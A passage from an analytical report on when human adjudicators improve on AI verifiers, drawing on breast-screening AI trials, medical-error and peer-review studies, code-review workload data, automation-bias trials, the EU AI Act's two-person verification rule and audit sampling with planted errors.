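| PRAIM | 6.7 per 1,000 | 5.7 per 1,000 | 3.7% with AI, 3.8% without | Not compared |
| ScreenTrustCAD (one radiologist plus AI, against two radiologists) | 261 | 250 | 4% fewer with AI | One first reader instead of two |

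MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it was randomised and followed the women afterwards. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically.

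None of these studies compared human adjudication with no adjudication. They show that AI can improve a process in which people settle the disputes, but not how much those people contribute.

### Who was right when they disagreed?

PRAIM gives some indication, because it recorded what happened when the radiologists and the AI disagreed:

| Disagreement | Cases | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
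| AI tagged the examination normal, but it went to consensus | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
| Radiologist passed the examination, then accepted the AI's alert | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |

Of the women recalled after a radiologist accepted an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 1% of those recalled despite a normal tag. This comparison somewhat favours the AI because the 38% figure excludes 1,156 alerts that radiologists saw and rejected. Nobody yet knows how many of the women with rejected alerts had cancer.

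Readers who overruled the normal tag found 20 cancers but also made 1,885 needless recalls, about 94 per cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall someone needlessly. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Compared with ordinary double reading, this would have cut reading work by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while still finding 16.7% more cancers.

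The same trade-off affects the five independent verifiers in the cost example. Suppose a human adjudicator is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs. On 3–2 votes to accept, the adjudicator makes about three errors, compared with 13 for the majority. On 4–1 votes to accept, the adjudicator catches 2.6 bad outputs but wrongly rejects 18 good ones. The majority is already right on 98.5% of these 4–1 votes, so the adjudicator makes the decisions less accurate.

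### Are people more accurate?

Radiologists are specialists working on a task that doctors have studied for decades. On newer kinds of work, people may be less accurate than the verifiers they are supposed to correct. As described earlier, models found errors in mathematical proofs that expert annotators missed, and there is similar evidence from peer review.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 expert reviews of 124 papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The experts had written their reviews for a service that pays them to help authors improve draft papers. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Inside Higher Ed reports that GPT-5.5 rated the AI review higher in every pair of human and AI reviews, and that three former journal editors who compared ten pairs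 preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

The editors' sample was small, and the study measured how good the reviews were, not whether they led to correct decisions. The service had told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington also cite a comparison of 119 articles at another journal, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Still, their own result makes it hard to assume that an expert will improve on a strong model's review.

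Human adjudicators also disagree with each other. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked the errors they noticed, and GPT-5 searched for others. Adjudicators then judged 834 passages. On nearly all of these, the first readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

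A typical first reader found 21% of what the medical experts decided were errors, and GPT-5 found 71%. This comparison favours GPT-5, since the experts reviewed many passages only because it had flagged them. In new runs whose findings nobody had adjudicated, models still found far more errors than a typical first reader.

Two medical experts judged 114 of the passages and disagreed on 19% of them. Two fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, disagreed on 33% of another 203. The experts' 81% agreement is barely above chance. They judged about 89% of the passages to be wrong, and two people who did that at random would agree 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). On these disputed passages, one expert's verdict is therefore of little use for predicting another's.

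Some of the disagreement came from different standards, such as whether a missing fact or a bad citation counts as an error. Clearer instructions could reduce that kind of disagreement. But in 12% of their initial judgments, the experts said they needed to do more research, which suggests that the facts were also hard to establish. A developer should have two people judge some of the same disputed outputs before treating either person's verdict as correct.

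### Do people have time?

Even an excellent adjudicator can review only a limited number of disputes. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* describes a breast-screening service that used AI to send more examinations to arbitration after double reading. The extra arbitration found 24 more cancers and took roughly 100 additional reviews for each one. Before full use, the service made the AI more selective to fit the staff's workload, reducing the share of examinations it flagged from 11.2% to 7.4%.

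Replacing a person with AI can also create more disputes for the remaining reviewers to settle. In a simulation using past Norwegian data, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* replaced one of two radiologists with AI. The share of examinations going to consensus rose from 8.8% to 10.4%, while cancers found fell from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000. Settling the extra disagreements would therefore offset part of the work saved on first readings.

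Review work is growing faster at software companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the code changes each engineer completed. The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

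| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had little spare capacity for careful review, and that sending them more work mostly produced quick approvals. If the same thing happened with escalated outputs, escalation would mostly delay their acceptance.

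Engineers did not later reverse a larger share of changes when there was less human review, so the reduction caused no obvious drop in quality. However, that measure misses many defects, and He et al. could not rule out damage that takes longer to appear.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of changes written by AI agents, and visible human involvement in 16%. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review was becoming more common. Of the projects with changes from AI agents, 34% merged all of them without review in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a median gap of eight percentage points between human review rates for AI-written and other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting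 by contributor.

### Should adjudicators see the verdicts first?

A person who sees a model's answer may adopt its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

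Physicians whose advice included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points averaged over all six patients. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the three flawed ones lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without it. Some of the difference may come from the loss of good advice.

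Showing people more verdicts can help if it alerts them to a bad answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so the benefit of the rating alone is unclear.

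Screening programmes differ in what they show adjudicators and when. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbitrator sees both earlier decisions and may have made one of them. PRAIM's safety net activates only after the radiologist has reached a decision, which makes it harder to follow the AI without examining the images.

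Cecil and Freedman used a similar order. Their medical experts judged a passage alone, then read the comments from the first readers and GPT-5 and could revise their judgment. Some experts who had initially seen no error changed their minds. The comments may have pointed out real mistakes or persuaded the experts of false ones, and the study can't fully separate the two.

The compromise mentioned earlier, having reviewers judge first and then read the objections, seems the best default, although none of these trials compared it directly with the alternatives. It also lets a developer record how often reviewers change their minds and, where the truth later becomes known, whether they were right to.

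### When the law requires two people to agree

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act bars organisations from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

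The rule does not apply until 2 December 2027, because a 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for this category of high-risk system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A second reviewer adds more protection when the two reviewers' errors are independent. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both would confirm only 4%. If seeing the same high-confidence match from the system gives their errors a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 12%.

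### What a less accurate reviewer can still add

A person who is no better than the verifiers at reading the same material can still be useful, for example by obtaining evidence that the verifiers don't have. In breast screening, radiologists who seriously suspect cancer recall the woman, and a biopsy can show whether she has it. Someone adjudicating an AI system's work might similarly repeat an experiment, ask the customer what they meant or check a record that the system can't access.

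People can also have the authority to decide what the verifiers should check. If two verifiers disagree because one counts a missing warning as an error and the other doesn't, a doctor or hospital responsible for the answer can set the standard.

People can also audit random samples of accepted outputs, as described earlier. Breast screening has a delayed version of this audit, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. In MASAI, ordinary double reading missed about a quarter of cancers, and the programme could not have learned this by reviewing only disputed examinations.

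In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal, and further assessment found 20 cancers among them. An audit of a random tenth of these examinations would have found only about two of the cancers, but it would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 2,400 of the examinations had a cancer that the usual process could find.

An audit sample is less informative when the auditor misses errors. The earlier calculation assumed a perfect auditor and required 119 accepted outputs with no errors to show that fewer than 2.5% were bad. An auditor who notices only 21% of errors, like a typical first reader in the medical study, would need a sample of about 570.

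Developers can estimate how much an auditor misses by planting known errors in the sample. Cecil and Freedman's data included answers to prompts designed to produce a factual error. In 35 passages where an error should have appeared, neither the first readers nor GPT-5 had reported one. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, so the estimate is approximate.

Auditors should also not know which outputs have already passed. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Spending less time on tagged examinations may be sensible when most of the tags are right, but an audit is meant to test whether they are. Mixing accepted outputs with rejected ones and planted errors gives the auditor a reason to read each one carefully.
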